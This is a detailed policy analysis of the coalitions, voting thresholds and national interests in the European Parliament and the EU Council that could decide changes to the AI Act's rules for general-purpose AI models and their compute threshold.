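The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) can pass a bill on the rules for general-purpose AI models either with the centre or with the groups to its right. Hardly any majority is possible without it. A coalition with the centre would be larger. A coalition with the right would have enough seats to pass a bill but would struggle to stop a delegated act, because an objection needs a majority of all members and some are always absent.

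Parliament has voted on the systemic-risk duties only once, when it approved the whole AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Many of those members have since left, so evidence about the current Parliament has to come from votes on other parts of the Act and on other laws.

### Seats and thresholds

HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* compiles the official record of the vote on 16 June 2026. It includes absent members, so it also shows each group's size. The 2024 figures come from the European Parliament's results page.

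| Group | Political position | Seats, July 2024 | Seats, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | Centre-right | 188 | 184 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Centre-left | 136 | 136 |
| Patriots for Europe | Far right | 84 | 85 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | National-conservative | 78 | 81 |
| Renew Europe | Liberal | 77 | 77 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Green and regionalist | 53 | 53 |
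| The Left | Left | 46 | 45 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | Far right | 25 | 27 |
| Non-attached members | Mixed | 33 | 30 |
| Total | | 720 | 718 |

According to Fakti.bg's *Centrists in the EP seek a deal through the European Commission*, the Socialists had lost a seat and Renew had gained one by December 2026. The three central groups therefore still had 397 seats in total.

A bill passes at first reading if more members vote for it than against it. Abstentions and absences do not count, so they lower the number of votes the bill needs.

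Parliament can object to a delegated act only by a majority of all its members, which is 361 votes when every seat is filled and 360 when one or two are empty. It needs the same majority to oppose renewal of the Commission's delegated powers, or to amend or reject the Council's text at second reading. In these votes, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If Parliament voted by 340 to 300 to reject a Council text that weakened Article 55, the rejection would fail, and the text would become law unless 361 members agreed in time to amend or reject it.

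The next table uses the June seats. It assumes that every member votes and that everyone outside the coalition votes against it.

| Coalition | Seats | Defectors it can bear on a bill if they vote against | Defectors it can bear on a bill if they abstain | Compared with 361 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP, S&D, Renew | 397 | 37 | 75 | 36 to spare |
| EPP, S&D, Renew, Greens | 450 | 90 | 181 | 89 to spare |
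| EPP, ECR, Patriots | 350 | None; it loses by 18 | None | 11 short |
| EPP, ECR, Patriots, ESN | 377 | 17 | 35 | 16 to spare |
| S&D, Renew, Greens, the Left | 311 | None; it loses by 96 | None | 50 short |

If every member votes, the EPP and the two larger groups to its right need ESN or at least 10 votes from elsewhere to form a majority. ESN includes Alternative for Germany, which the EPP's German members have particular reasons to avoid.

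### What absences do to an objection

Real turnout is lower, at about nine in ten members (654 of 718) in June 2026. The EPP, Socialists and Renew had 365 members voting, so a fully united centre would have had four more than the 361 votes needed. The EPP and the three groups to its right had 342 members voting, 19 too few. Groups can bring in more members for an important vote, but turnout was also about nine in ten for the objection to the gas and nuclear rules in 2022.

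This matters most for the compute threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, opposition would most likely come from the Socialists, the Greens and the Left. Together they have 234 seats, or 311 with all of Renew. They would still need at least 50 more votes, mostly from the EPP or the far right, so Parliament is unlikely to stop an increase unless the EPP opposes it.

If the Commission lowered the threshold, the right would have enough seats to object. With ordinary attendance, however, it would be about 20 votes short, and some Renew members might supply them. The need for 361 votes also makes it harder to block the renewal of the Commission's delegated powers in 2029. Members who dislike how the Commission has used those powers would have to assemble that majority shortly before an election.

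### Three roll calls

The table shows how the groups voted (for, against or abstaining) in three recent votes on simplification. The November 2025 figures come from HowTheyVote.eu's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*, and the March 2026 figures come from a count of the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026).

| Group | Sustainability omnibus, 13 November 2025 | Position on the AI omnibus, 26 March 2026 | Final AI omnibus, 16 June 2026 |
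|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 172–1–1 | 167–0–0 | 167–0–1 |
| S&D | 15–109–0 | 101–2–3 | 114–4–11 |
| Patriots | 76–0–0 | 83–0–0 | 20–6–51 |
| ECR | 71–0–0 | 74–0–0 | 13–0–62 |
| Renew | 17–46–1 | 57–0–12 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens | 0–47–0 | 38–7–3 | 35–2–9 |
| The Left | 0–40–0 | 9–25–3 | 8–31–2 |
| ESN | 23–0–0 | 25–0–2 | 0–0–22 |
| Non-attached | 8–6–11 | 15–11–0 | 9–14–5 |
| Total | 382–249–13 | 569–45–23 | 423–57–174 |

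None of these votes was on the systemic-risk duties, which the AI omnibus did not change. The sustainability omnibus concerned what large companies must report and check in their supply chains.

The votes on individual amendments are no better a guide to how Parliament would vote on the rules for general-purpose models. Parliament's record for 26 March lists 30 votes on the AI omnibus, and none has a heading that refers to Articles 51 to 55. Four concern Article 75, which covers the supervision of AI systems built on general-purpose models. Another concerns an amendment to Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release. The record doesn't give that amendment's wording, and the exemption is still in the law. The record lists three committee amendments without an article number.

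In the June vote, the three central groups supplied 338 of the 423 votes in favour. That was far more than they needed to pass a bill with 57 opponents, but 23 short of the majority of all members needed for an objection. An objection with the same support from these groups would therefore have needed the Greens' votes too.

### How the EPP changed partners in three weeks

The sustainability omnibus shows how quickly a deal in the centre can fail. On 22 October 2025, Parliament rejected a compromise from its Legal Affairs Committee by 318 votes to 309, with 34 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects negotiating mandate on simplification of CSRD and CSDDD Directives*. The compromise would have passed if five opponents had voted for it instead.

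The EPP then turned to the groups on its right for votes. On 13 November, Parliament adopted amendments by Jörgen Warborn, the Swedish EPP member in charge of the bill, that deleted many of the obligations. They passed with the votes of the EPP, the Patriots, ECR and ESN, according to Agence Europe's *Sweeping simplification objectives cement alliance between right and far right*. The amended text limited sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees on average and at least EUR 450 million in net sales.

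The four groups supplied 342 votes, enough to win even if every other supporter had voted against. But an objection requires 361 votes, and the total passed that number only because 15 Socialists, 17 Renew members and 8 non-attached members also voted for the text.

This is the clearest precedent for a bill that loosens the model rules without the Socialists. The EPP could negotiate with the centre first and turn to the groups on its right when the compromise failed. That option gives it a strong position in any negotiation with the Socialists, who have no comparable alternative because the groups to the left of the EPP are far short of a majority.

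The sustainability precedent is still only a rough guide to a vote on Article 55. Companies in every member state had to follow the sustainability rules, so MEPs heard from firms in their own constituencies. Article 55's systemic-risk duties apply to a small number of developers, most of them American. An MEP who wants to help local manufacturers has much less reason to care whether OpenAI must test its models.

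### Does the far right always vote for deregulation?

Judging by the November vote, the far right looks like a reliable partner for anyone who wants fewer rules. Every Patriots, ECR and ESN member who took part voted in favour. In March 2026, 182 of the 184 members of these groups who took part also supported Parliament's position on the AI omnibus.

Three months later, only 33 of them voted for the final law, while 135 abstained. The Patriots asked Parliament to reject the deal, but their motion lost by 468 votes to 135, with 51 abstentions, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

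Their abstentions fit a preference for deregulation. Piotr Müller, a Polish ECR member, said the law did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development, and the Patriots and ESN also thought it did not go far enough. But the abstentions also show that these groups may withhold support from a modest bill. If the centre-left votes against a bill, the right can pass it alone with at most 35 abstentions, so such a bill would have failed if 51 Patriots had abstained.

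The data and privacy omnibus is harder to reconcile with the claim. The privacy campaign group noyb reports that far-right groups have increasingly opposed it, while most EPP members favour looser digital rules and the centre-left wants to keep the current ones (The Paypers (2026)). Part of the bill concerns AI training, so far-right groups are opposing deregulation in an area close to the rules on general-purpose AI models.

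noyb itself opposes the bill, and Parliament had not adopted a position when it made this assessment, so there is no roll call to check it against. The group's analysis, noyb's *Ranking* (2026), covers more than 1,000 amendments by members, but tabling an amendment is cheap and many members will drop theirs in a compromise. The report is still plausible. A party can want fewer duties for factories and farms while distrusting large foreign technology companies with people's data.

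Raising the compute threshold would mostly help companies behind the frontier, including Mistral, and a nationalist party could support that as help for European industry. Removing the evaluation duty would also help OpenAI and Google. The far right's votes for a higher threshold would therefore be weak evidence that it would support removing the duty.

### What the groups want from the model rules

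Most political groups have said much more about high-risk systems than about the rules for general-purpose AI models in Articles 51 to 55. Statements by individual members are the main evidence of their groups' positions on these rules, but their colleagues may not share those views.

The EPP votes as a block; in June, one member abstained and none voted against. But two of its most prominent members on AI disagree about testing and new duties. Arba Kokalari opposes new duties, while Axel Voss wants compulsory outside tests. A bill on testing before release would probably divide them, while a simple proposal to raise the threshold might not.

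The Socialists generally want to require more of developers, although some, such as Kristian Vigenin, would rather apply the current law first. The group's French members mostly abstained on the AI omnibus, and some voted against the final agreement, as Electron Libre's *AI Omnibus* describes.

Renew considered the June simplification too modest, but most of the group voted for it. French members again differed from the rest of the group, making up 11 of the 12 Renew members who abstained in March. EUmatrix's *European Parliament* describes Dutch and other northern liberals as a minority in the group that is more open to working with the right. In November 2025, 17 Renew members voted with the right on sustainability. A similar number could make up for many of the far right's absences.

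The Greens and the Left said there was no need to reopen the AI Act, though both welcomed the ban on nudification apps. Most Greens still voted for the omnibus, which suggests they will accept a bill they dislike if it contains something they value. Most of the Left voted against it. Of the nine Left members who supported it in March, eight belonged to Italy's Five Star Movement.

ECR wants further simplification but is also split. Brothers of Italy, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, has built its strategy on access to the EPP and a working relationship with von der Leyen, according to EUmatrix. Poland's Law and Justice party supported efforts to remove von der Leyen's Commission. The Italians may therefore accept a moderate bill that the Poles reject as too weak. The Patriots and ESN have asked for more simplification of the Act in general, but it is hard to tell from that how they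 would treat a duty to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents.

National interests also affect the vote. In June, across all groups, 7 French members voted for, 9 voted against and 57 abstained, while 66 German members voted for, 11 voted against and 13 abstained. A bill that affected Mistral could easily unite French members who normally oppose each other.

#### Votes for a stricter bill

Supporters of tighter rules need some of the EPP to vote with them or enough of it to abstain. If the Socialists, Renew, Greens and Left all backed a duty to secure models during testing, it would have 311 votes. With everyone else present and opposed, it would need another 49, roughly a quarter of the EPP. If the whole EPP abstained, the duty would pass by 311 to 223.

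Keeping the support of all of Renew and the Left would be difficult, so 49 is probably too low an estimate. But Voss's position suggests that some EPP members might vote for a narrow bill. They would be less likely to do so if it also added paperwork for companies whose models were already on the market.

### Committees and rapporteurs

Two committees have shared responsibility for the AI Act since the original negotiations. The Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) deals with product rules and trade within the EU, and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) deals with privacy and fundamental rights. Under the joint procedure they meet and vote together, so neither can adopt a separate report that favours its own position.

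Each committee appoints a rapporteur, the member who drafts its report and leads negotiations on it. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) lists Kokalari from the EPP and Michael McNamara, an Irish Renew member, as the rapporteurs for the AI omnibus. The rapporteurs for the original Act were Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian Renew member, neither of whom was from the EPP.

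Political groups bid for rapporteur posts with points that reflect their size. Groups that don't win the post appoint "shadow rapporteurs" to negotiate for them. The rapporteur writes the first draft, proposes compromises and negotiates with the Council in the trilogues, and so has a lot of influence over which amendments reach a vote in a form that can pass. If Kokalari handled the next bill, supporters of new testing duties would have to persuade or outvote a rapporteur who has argued against such duties.

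Rapporteurs can't impose a result, though. In 2025 the Patriots won the rapporteur's post for the EU's 2040 climate target, and their rapporteur, the Czech member Ondřej Knotek, wanted to reject the target. Parliament voted for it anyway. On the same day, the EPP worked with different partners, on the right, to pass the sustainability omnibus.

The data omnibus shows how much the choice of committee and rapporteur can matter. The industry committee's lead negotiator is Aura Salla, a Finnish EPP member who used to run Meta's EU affairs. Seven organisations asked for her removal over a possible conflict of interest. She says she has followed the transparency rules and has no financial or personal interest in the outcome. Her co-rapporteur Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian Socialist, wants to leave the definition of personal data unchanged. Members tabled 1,840 amendments, and the rapporteurs hope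 for a committee vote before February 2027 (Lider's *Kraj cookie bannera?* (2026)).

If a future bill on models also went to the industry committee, competitiveness would probably get more attention. A bill confined to the AI Act would more likely return to the internal market (IMCO) and civil liberties (LIBE) committees, because they already know the law. Since 2024 these two committees have run a working group on how the Commission applies it, with Benifei and McNamara as its first co-chairs.

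A comfortable vote in committee does not guarantee one in the full Parliament. The IMCO and LIBE committees adopted their position on the AI omnibus by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. They approved the final deal by 93 to 4, with 15 abstentions, or about 13% of those voting (Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026)). Two weeks later, 27% of those voting in the full Parliament abstained on the deal.

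Amendments to the model rules have little chance at that final stage. In June, ECR's amendments never came to a vote because a majority had already backed the agreed text. An amendment to Article 55 would have a far better chance when Parliament first sets its negotiating position, since it could then become part of the bargaining with the Council.

The committees also examine the Commission's delegated acts and can recommend an objection. If they do not, a political group or a twentieth of the members can propose one. Getting a motion onto the agenda is therefore fairly easy, but finding the 361 votes needed to pass it is hard.

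### A pact in the centre

In the autumn of 2026 the EPP, Socialists and Renew were negotiating a written agreement for the second half of Parliament's term. The Socialists and Renew suspended the talks on 25 November, after the EPP backed a right-wing amendment on environmental red tape despite an earlier deal with the two groups.

Under a draft from the talks, the responsible commissioner would meet members of the three groups before publishing a sensitive proposal. According to Fakti.bg, the groups had not settled whether they must seek majorities that include all three, or whether agreements reached in committee would bind them in the full Parliament. If they firmly committed to both, the EPP could no longer do what it did with the sustainability omnibus, at least on the bills the pact covers.

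The pact may cover only some bills. UA.News' *EU conservatives and socialists split over migration* reports that the three groups promise to try for centrist deals on listed files and that the draft pact leaves out deportations, border management and asylum. The groups could also list or leave out a second AI omnibus. Even a listed bill might gain little protection, because a promise to try is hard to enforce.

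Such a pact would be another way of excluding the Patriots. They are the third-largest group but hold no vice-presidency of Parliament and chair no committee, because the mainstream parties voted together against their candidates. The group has challenged this in the EU's courts, and Parliament's lawyers reply that judges cannot review the result of secret ballots, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Kiszivárgott a paktum tervezete* (2026), an article sympathetic to the group. The exclusion denies the Patriots control over agendas and meetings, but their 85 votes remain just as useful to the EPP.

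### After the 2029 elections

The three central groups could lose their majority at the next elections. Antena 3's *Politico* cites a Politico polling average from September 2026 in which they lose 49 seats. That would take them from 397 seats to 348, 13 short of the 361 needed for a majority. If the Greens kept their 53 seats, the four groups together would have 401 and could still pass a bill or stop a delegated act, but they would need to agree more often than they do now.

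The effect on a right-wing coalition is less clear, because the EPP belongs to both coalitions. If the EPP lost 20 seats and the groups to its right gained 50, the right-wing coalition would grow from 377 seats to 407, but the EPP would hold a smaller share of them. The other groups could then ask for more in return for their votes, including rapporteurships on laws such as the AI Act.

Polls taken almost three years before an election are a poor forecast of the result, and national parties can change groups after the election. Parliament's current members will decide any bill that it finishes by the spring of 2029.

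## Which governments could carry or block a change in the Council?

Germany, France and Italy can block a new law on general-purpose AI models if any other government joins them. Those four governments could not stop the Commission from changing the compute threshold by delegated act, because at least 20 of the 27 governments would have to object. France and Germany have both wanted a higher threshold. No government appears to have publicly asked to remove the Article 55 duties.

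### Passing or blocking a law

The EU had about 450.4 million inhabitants at the start of 2025, according to Eurostat, its statistical office. Germany had 18.6% of them, France 15.2%, Italy 13.1%, Spain 10.9% and Poland 8.1%. Romania and the Netherlands had about 4% each, and the other 20 countries together had the remaining 26%. Each year the Council adopts its own population figures for voting, but the shares change slowly.

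Germany, France and Italy together have 46.9% of the EU's population, far more than the 35% a blocking minority needs, but a blocking minority must also include at least four states. If those three voted against a bill and the other 24 governments voted for it, the bill would pass with supporters representing only 53.1% of the population. In practice, three countries this large would nearly always find a fourth to join them.

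Passing a law is much harder for them. They would need 12 more governments and another 18.1 percentage points of the EU's population. Adding Spain and Poland would bring them to 65.9% of the population, which is enough, but to only five of the 15 states required.

Small countries can block a bill by number alone. If 13 governments vote against it or abstain, only 14 are left, one short of the 15 needed to pass it. The 13 smallest member states together have less than 10% of the EU's population.

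Abstentions matter especially for Germany. When the parties in a German coalition disagree about an EU bill, the government often abstains, and officials in Brussels call this "the German vote". A dispute between two ministries in Berlin can therefore leave a bill without the support of a country that has 18.6% of the EU's population.

The committee that votes on implementing acts uses the same majorities, but if governments produce no qualified majority for or against a draft, the Commission can usually still adopt it unless a simple majority of them opposes it. If the draft concerns human health or safety, however, the Commission needs a qualified majority in favour. Without one, it has to revise the draft or take it to an appeal committee. This exception would arguably cover common rules to replace the code of practice, since much of the code is about preventing serious harm.

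### Objecting to a delegated act

Article 290 TFEU requires "a qualified majority" for the Council to object to a delegated act, but doesn't specify which of the treaties' two kinds applies. The ordinary kind requires 55% of states with 65% of the population, and applies when the Council acts on a Commission proposal. In most other cases, Article 238(2) TFEU requires 72% of states with 65% of the population.

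The higher threshold, 72% of member states, applies when the Council objects to a delegated act, because the Commission has already adopted the act and the Council isn't acting on a proposal. With 27 members, that means 20 governments.

Past cases are consistent with this. When the Commission presented its rules on gas and nuclear power in February 2022, it said that the Council would need at least 20 governments with 65% of the population to object. In the 2019 dispute over connected cars, 21 of the then 28 governments opposed the rules. This was the smallest number that could have succeeded, because 72% of 28 is 20.16.

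Article 238(2) also lacks the rule that a blocking minority must include at least four states. On its wording, three governments representing more than 35% of the population can defeat an objection to a delegated act by themselves. Germany, France and Italy could therefore protect a delegated act from an objection by the other 24 governments, even though those 24 could outvote them on a law.

| Governments acting together | Share of EU population | Can they block a law? | Can they stop a delegated act? | Can they protect one from objection? |
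|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 46.9% | No, they need a fourth | No | Yes |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.0% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany, France, Austria, Luxembourg | 36.0% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Italy, Spain, Poland, Netherlands | 36.1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| The 13 smallest states | 9.6% | Yes | No | Yes |
| All except Germany, France and Italy | 53.1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| All except Germany and France | 66.2% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

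If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, France and Germany, which together have 33.8% of the EU's population, could block a Council objection with one medium-sized ally such as Czechia. If the Commission lowered the threshold instead, France and Germany would need 18 more governments to join them in objecting. The eight smallest states, with about 3% of the population, could block that objection by abstaining.

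The Council needs the same majority to revoke the Commission's delegated powers or to oppose their renewal before the deadline of 1 May 2029, because neither decision starts from a Commission proposal.

Governments have more influence before the Commission adopts anything, because the Commission has little to gain from annoying large countries whose votes it needs for the budget and other laws. They can also raise the threshold in the AI Board. The Irish government, which holds the Council presidency, chaired the Board's meeting of 18 November 2026, where members discussed new AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Board also endorsed new rules under which it will elect a chair for two years. The next meeting, expected in early March 2027, will be the first under those rules. A government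 that wants the threshold on the agenda will then face the same chair for two years and can't wait for a friendlier presidency.

### The paper of November 2023

France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest countries, first tried to prevent binding rules for these models in November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act. In a joint paper that Reuters and Euractiv obtained, they argued that the risks lay in the uses of AI and not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, then the usual term for what the Act calls general-purpose AI models.

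Developers would have had to publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's abilities and limits and how its developer has tested it. They would have faced no penalties at first, but the EU could have set up a system of sanctions later if they broke their commitments over some period.

Parliament wanted binding duties, and Spain, which held the presidency and negotiated for the Council, was working on a compromise with stricter rules for the most powerful models. The three governments represented enough of the EU's population to block a deal and needed only one more government to join them, but they did not block it. The agreement of December 2023 included binding duties and fines, though it limited the heaviest duties to models with systemic risk and gave codes of practice a large role in showing compliance.

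France held out longest against the deal. President Emmanuel Macron complained within days of it that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce or invent. French officials looked for allies over the following weeks, but Germany declared its support at the end of January 2024, and the ambassadors of all 27 countries endorsed the text on 2 February. France alone has less than half of the population needed to block a law, so it had little choice but to accept the deal once Germany and Italy had done so.

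The episode mainly shows that leaked positions don't reliably predict votes. Three governments that could have formed the core of a blocking minority voted for most of what they had opposed, because they also wanted an AI Act. A future bill on the model rules might be easier to block, because the existing law would stay in force if the bill failed.

### What governments have asked for since 2025

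Public evidence about the threshold comes mostly from MLex, a subscription service, and some of its reports are based on internal documents. The table notes the evidence for each position.

| Government | Date | Request | Bears on systemic-risk duties? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | January 2025 | A new threshold, criteria and indicators by 2 August 2025 | Yes | Leaked document, MLex |
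| Sweden | June 2025 | A pause in the Act, because standards were missing | Hardly | Public statement by the prime minister |
| France and Germany | July 2025 | A higher threshold | Yes | Paywalled report, MLex |
| France and Germany | November 2025 | A 12-month delay to the high-risk duties | No | Public joint position |
| Several, not named | December 2025 | Clearer criteria for that delay | No | Internal document in a paywalled report, MLex |
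| Several, not named | April 2026 | An updated threshold, direction not given | Yes | Paywalled report, MLex |
| Finland | Autumn 2026 | An international body to monitor AI safety | Not directly | Newsletter summary of a paywalled POLITICO report |

France made the most detailed request, in a government paper of 20 January 2025 written for the Commission's first simplification package (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). It wanted the threshold updated before the model duties began to apply that August, but the Commission missed that date.

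In the same paper France asked for a "legislative pause" during the Commission's current term. It wanted guidelines, a finished code of practice and other help with compliance while the law stayed the same. A delegated act on the threshold fits that approach well. But France also favoured some new regulation. It wanted to extend the Digital Markets Act, which restricts dominant technology companies, to the entire AI value chain, and this would put more rules on large American companies.

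The paper does not say whether the new threshold should be higher or lower, but Bertuzzi reported six months later that France and Germany had pushed to raise it. His April 2026 article mentions pressure from EU governments without naming them or saying which change they wanted. Counting those governments as supporters of a higher threshold would be risky, since an outdated threshold can be too high as well as too low.

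National leaders have mostly talked about parts of the Act other than its rules on general-purpose models. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Macron said Europe had to simplify its rules and get back in step with the rest of the world. That June, Swedish Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called it confusing that the Act would start to apply without common standards, a complaint about its rules for high-risk systems. Sweden has held an election since then, so even that position may be out of date.

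France had wanted a legislative pause, but in November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany together called for a one-year delay to the high-risk duties, a change that required a new law. Two months earlier Denmark, which then held the presidency, had asked governments which parts of the AI Act they wanted to simplify and how to deal with late standards (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries asked for input on AI Act’s delays, simplification*).

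Finland may favour stricter rules. Uuk writes that Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries signed and the EU backed. Norway has no vote in the Council, and Finland could support international monitoring without wanting new duties in Article 55. But it is reasonable to expect Finland to resist a bill that weakened evaluations of the risks it was asking other countries to monitor.

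### What governments did with the omnibus

The omnibus gave governments a chance to reopen the model rules in 2026, but they showed little interest. In February the Cypriot presidency circulated a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), to the officials who prepare ambassadors' meetings. The text, marked LIMITE for restricted distribution, changes Chapter V only at Article 56(6), as the final law does.

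That one change reduced the governments' role. The 2024 law required the Commission and the Board to assess codes of practice together, but now the Board only gives an opinion. Governments accepted this even though the code is important in practice.

They cared much more about who supervises AI systems built on those models. The draft excludes AI in critical infrastructure from the AI Office's new responsibility for systems that companies build on their own models. The office would have to notify national authorities before restricting a system in their country. The draft also spells out the office's powers over these systems, including inspections of business premises and daily penalties for companies that refuse to cooperate.

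The final law lists more areas that stay with national authorities, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A proposal to give the AI Office wider powers would probably meet resistance in the same areas. A proposal to change the duties of a few model developers would take less away from national authorities.

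Governments also objected in December 2025 that the Commission's plan for delaying the high-risk duties lacked clear criteria and predictability, and even supporters of a pause had concerns (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries question proposed approach for delaying AI Act’s key duties*). The February draft replaced the plan with fixed dates. A threshold that moved automatically with the largest training run might meet the same objection.

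### Mistral and the machine builders

France's interest in Mistral gives it a direct interest in the systemic-risk rules, because the company is close to the current threshold and raising it to 10^26 FLOP would probably keep Mistral out of the systemic-risk class for years. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, is a shareholder. The Netherlands also has some interest in Mistral's success, since the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025.

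The French government is divided. Bertuzzi and Comte report that the economy ministry was promoting AI start-ups such as Mistral while the culture ministry sided with rights holders. The ministries disagreed over how much of their training content companies must disclose. Article 53 requires this disclosure, and Mistral would still have to comply if the compute threshold were raised. The culture ministry therefore has little reason to oppose a higher threshold, but it would probably fight a broader bill that weakened the copyright rules.

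Germany's main interest is in industrial AI, such as software inside cars and factory equipment, which falls under the rules for high-risk systems. The omnibus settled the dispute over machinery, and the remaining disputes concern products such as medical devices. These disputes do not affect how OpenAI or Mistral tests a model.

In 2023 Germany also had a domestic model developer to consider, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. The company has since stopped trying to compete with the largest general models and now focuses on helping customers use AI. This makes Germany's reported support for a higher threshold harder to explain by national interest. Germany may want to protect companies that modify large models, or it may expect less regulation to help European technology. But German manufacturers that build on other companies' models benefit when those models are secure and well documented, so looser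 rules would not serve all their interests.

Italy signed the 2023 paper, but no Italian company is near the compute threshold, and we found no recent Italian position on it. The three signatories may no longer form a bloc in Council votes, because only France has a strong and specific reason to care about the threshold.

Mistral could also get help other than lighter rules. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke to EU leaders at an informal summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026 (Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026)). The discussion of European models was largely about money, energy, computing power and dependence on foreign suppliers. The Brussels Times reports that the EU is mobilising around €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large computing centres. For a developer that needs to train bigger models, cheap computing power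 may be worth more than an exemption from Article 55.

António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, called clear oversight a precondition for public trust in AI. He also presented the AI Act as experience that lets the EU help shape international standards, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026). These general remarks commit no government to a vote. Still, leaders who recommend the Act to other countries would find it awkward to weaken its main rules on frontier models.

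### Presidencies and elections to 2029

The presidency of the Council changes every six months. It sets the agenda of most meetings, drafts compromise texts and negotiates with Parliament. It can decide how many meetings a bill gets, but it is supposed to be a neutral broker and cannot force a bill through.

| Half-year | Presidency | Main national elections | Relevant dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Lithuania | France (president, April), Finland, Estonia | Leaders discuss AI on 5 February |
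| Second half of 2027 | Greece | Spain (by August), Poland (autumn), Italy (by December) | Last chance to propose a bill that needs 16 months |
| First half of 2028 | Italy | | Negotiations on any such bill |
| Second half of 2028 | Latvia | Romania | Reports on governance and the AI Office, 2 August |
| First half of 2029 | Luxembourg | Germany (early in the year) | Deadline to oppose renewal of delegated powers, 1 May; European elections, June |
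| Second half of 2029 | Netherlands | | General evaluation of the Act, 2 August |

France, Italy, Spain and Poland, which together have 47.3% of the EU's population, all have national elections due in 2027. A bill proposed at the start of that year could face different governments in all four countries by the time the Council votes on it. The Commission might prefer to wait until 2028, but that would leave little time before the European elections.

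#### France in 2027

Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, so France will have a new president in May 2027. The far-right National Rally, which belongs to the Patriots group in the European Parliament, led most first-round polls in 2025. The new president may dissolve the National Assembly, in which case ministers could not settle their positions before the summer.

French support for Mistral would probably survive a change of government, because both the centrist parties and the National Rally, which campaigns on national sovereignty, have strong reasons to back a French competitor to American companies. A National Rally president would be more likely to differ from Macron over the Commission's powers, and might, for example, welcome a higher threshold but oppose a larger AI Office. It is much harder to predict how France would vote under such a president on testing duties that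 mainly affected American developers.

A change in France's position would not decide a bill on its own. If France came to support stricter rules, Germany and Italy could still block them with the Netherlands and one other state. If France became more hostile to the rules, it would need at least three allies to block a stricter bill and at least 14 to pass a looser one.

#### The other large countries

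Italy must hold a general election by December 2027 and takes over the Council presidency in January 2028. A government only a few weeks old might have to lead negotiations on a technical law, although the civil servants who do most of the work would have prepared for longer. Spain could also change course. It brokered the rules for powerful models in 2023 and set up a national AI supervisory agency before most other countries, but a new government might not share that enthusiasm.

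Germany's next regular election is due in early 2029, when the Council would have to take its last votes before the European elections. German coalition talks often last months, and an outgoing government tends to avoid new commitments during them. If Germany abstained for that reason, a bill would need the support of governments representing almost 80% of the rest of the EU's population.
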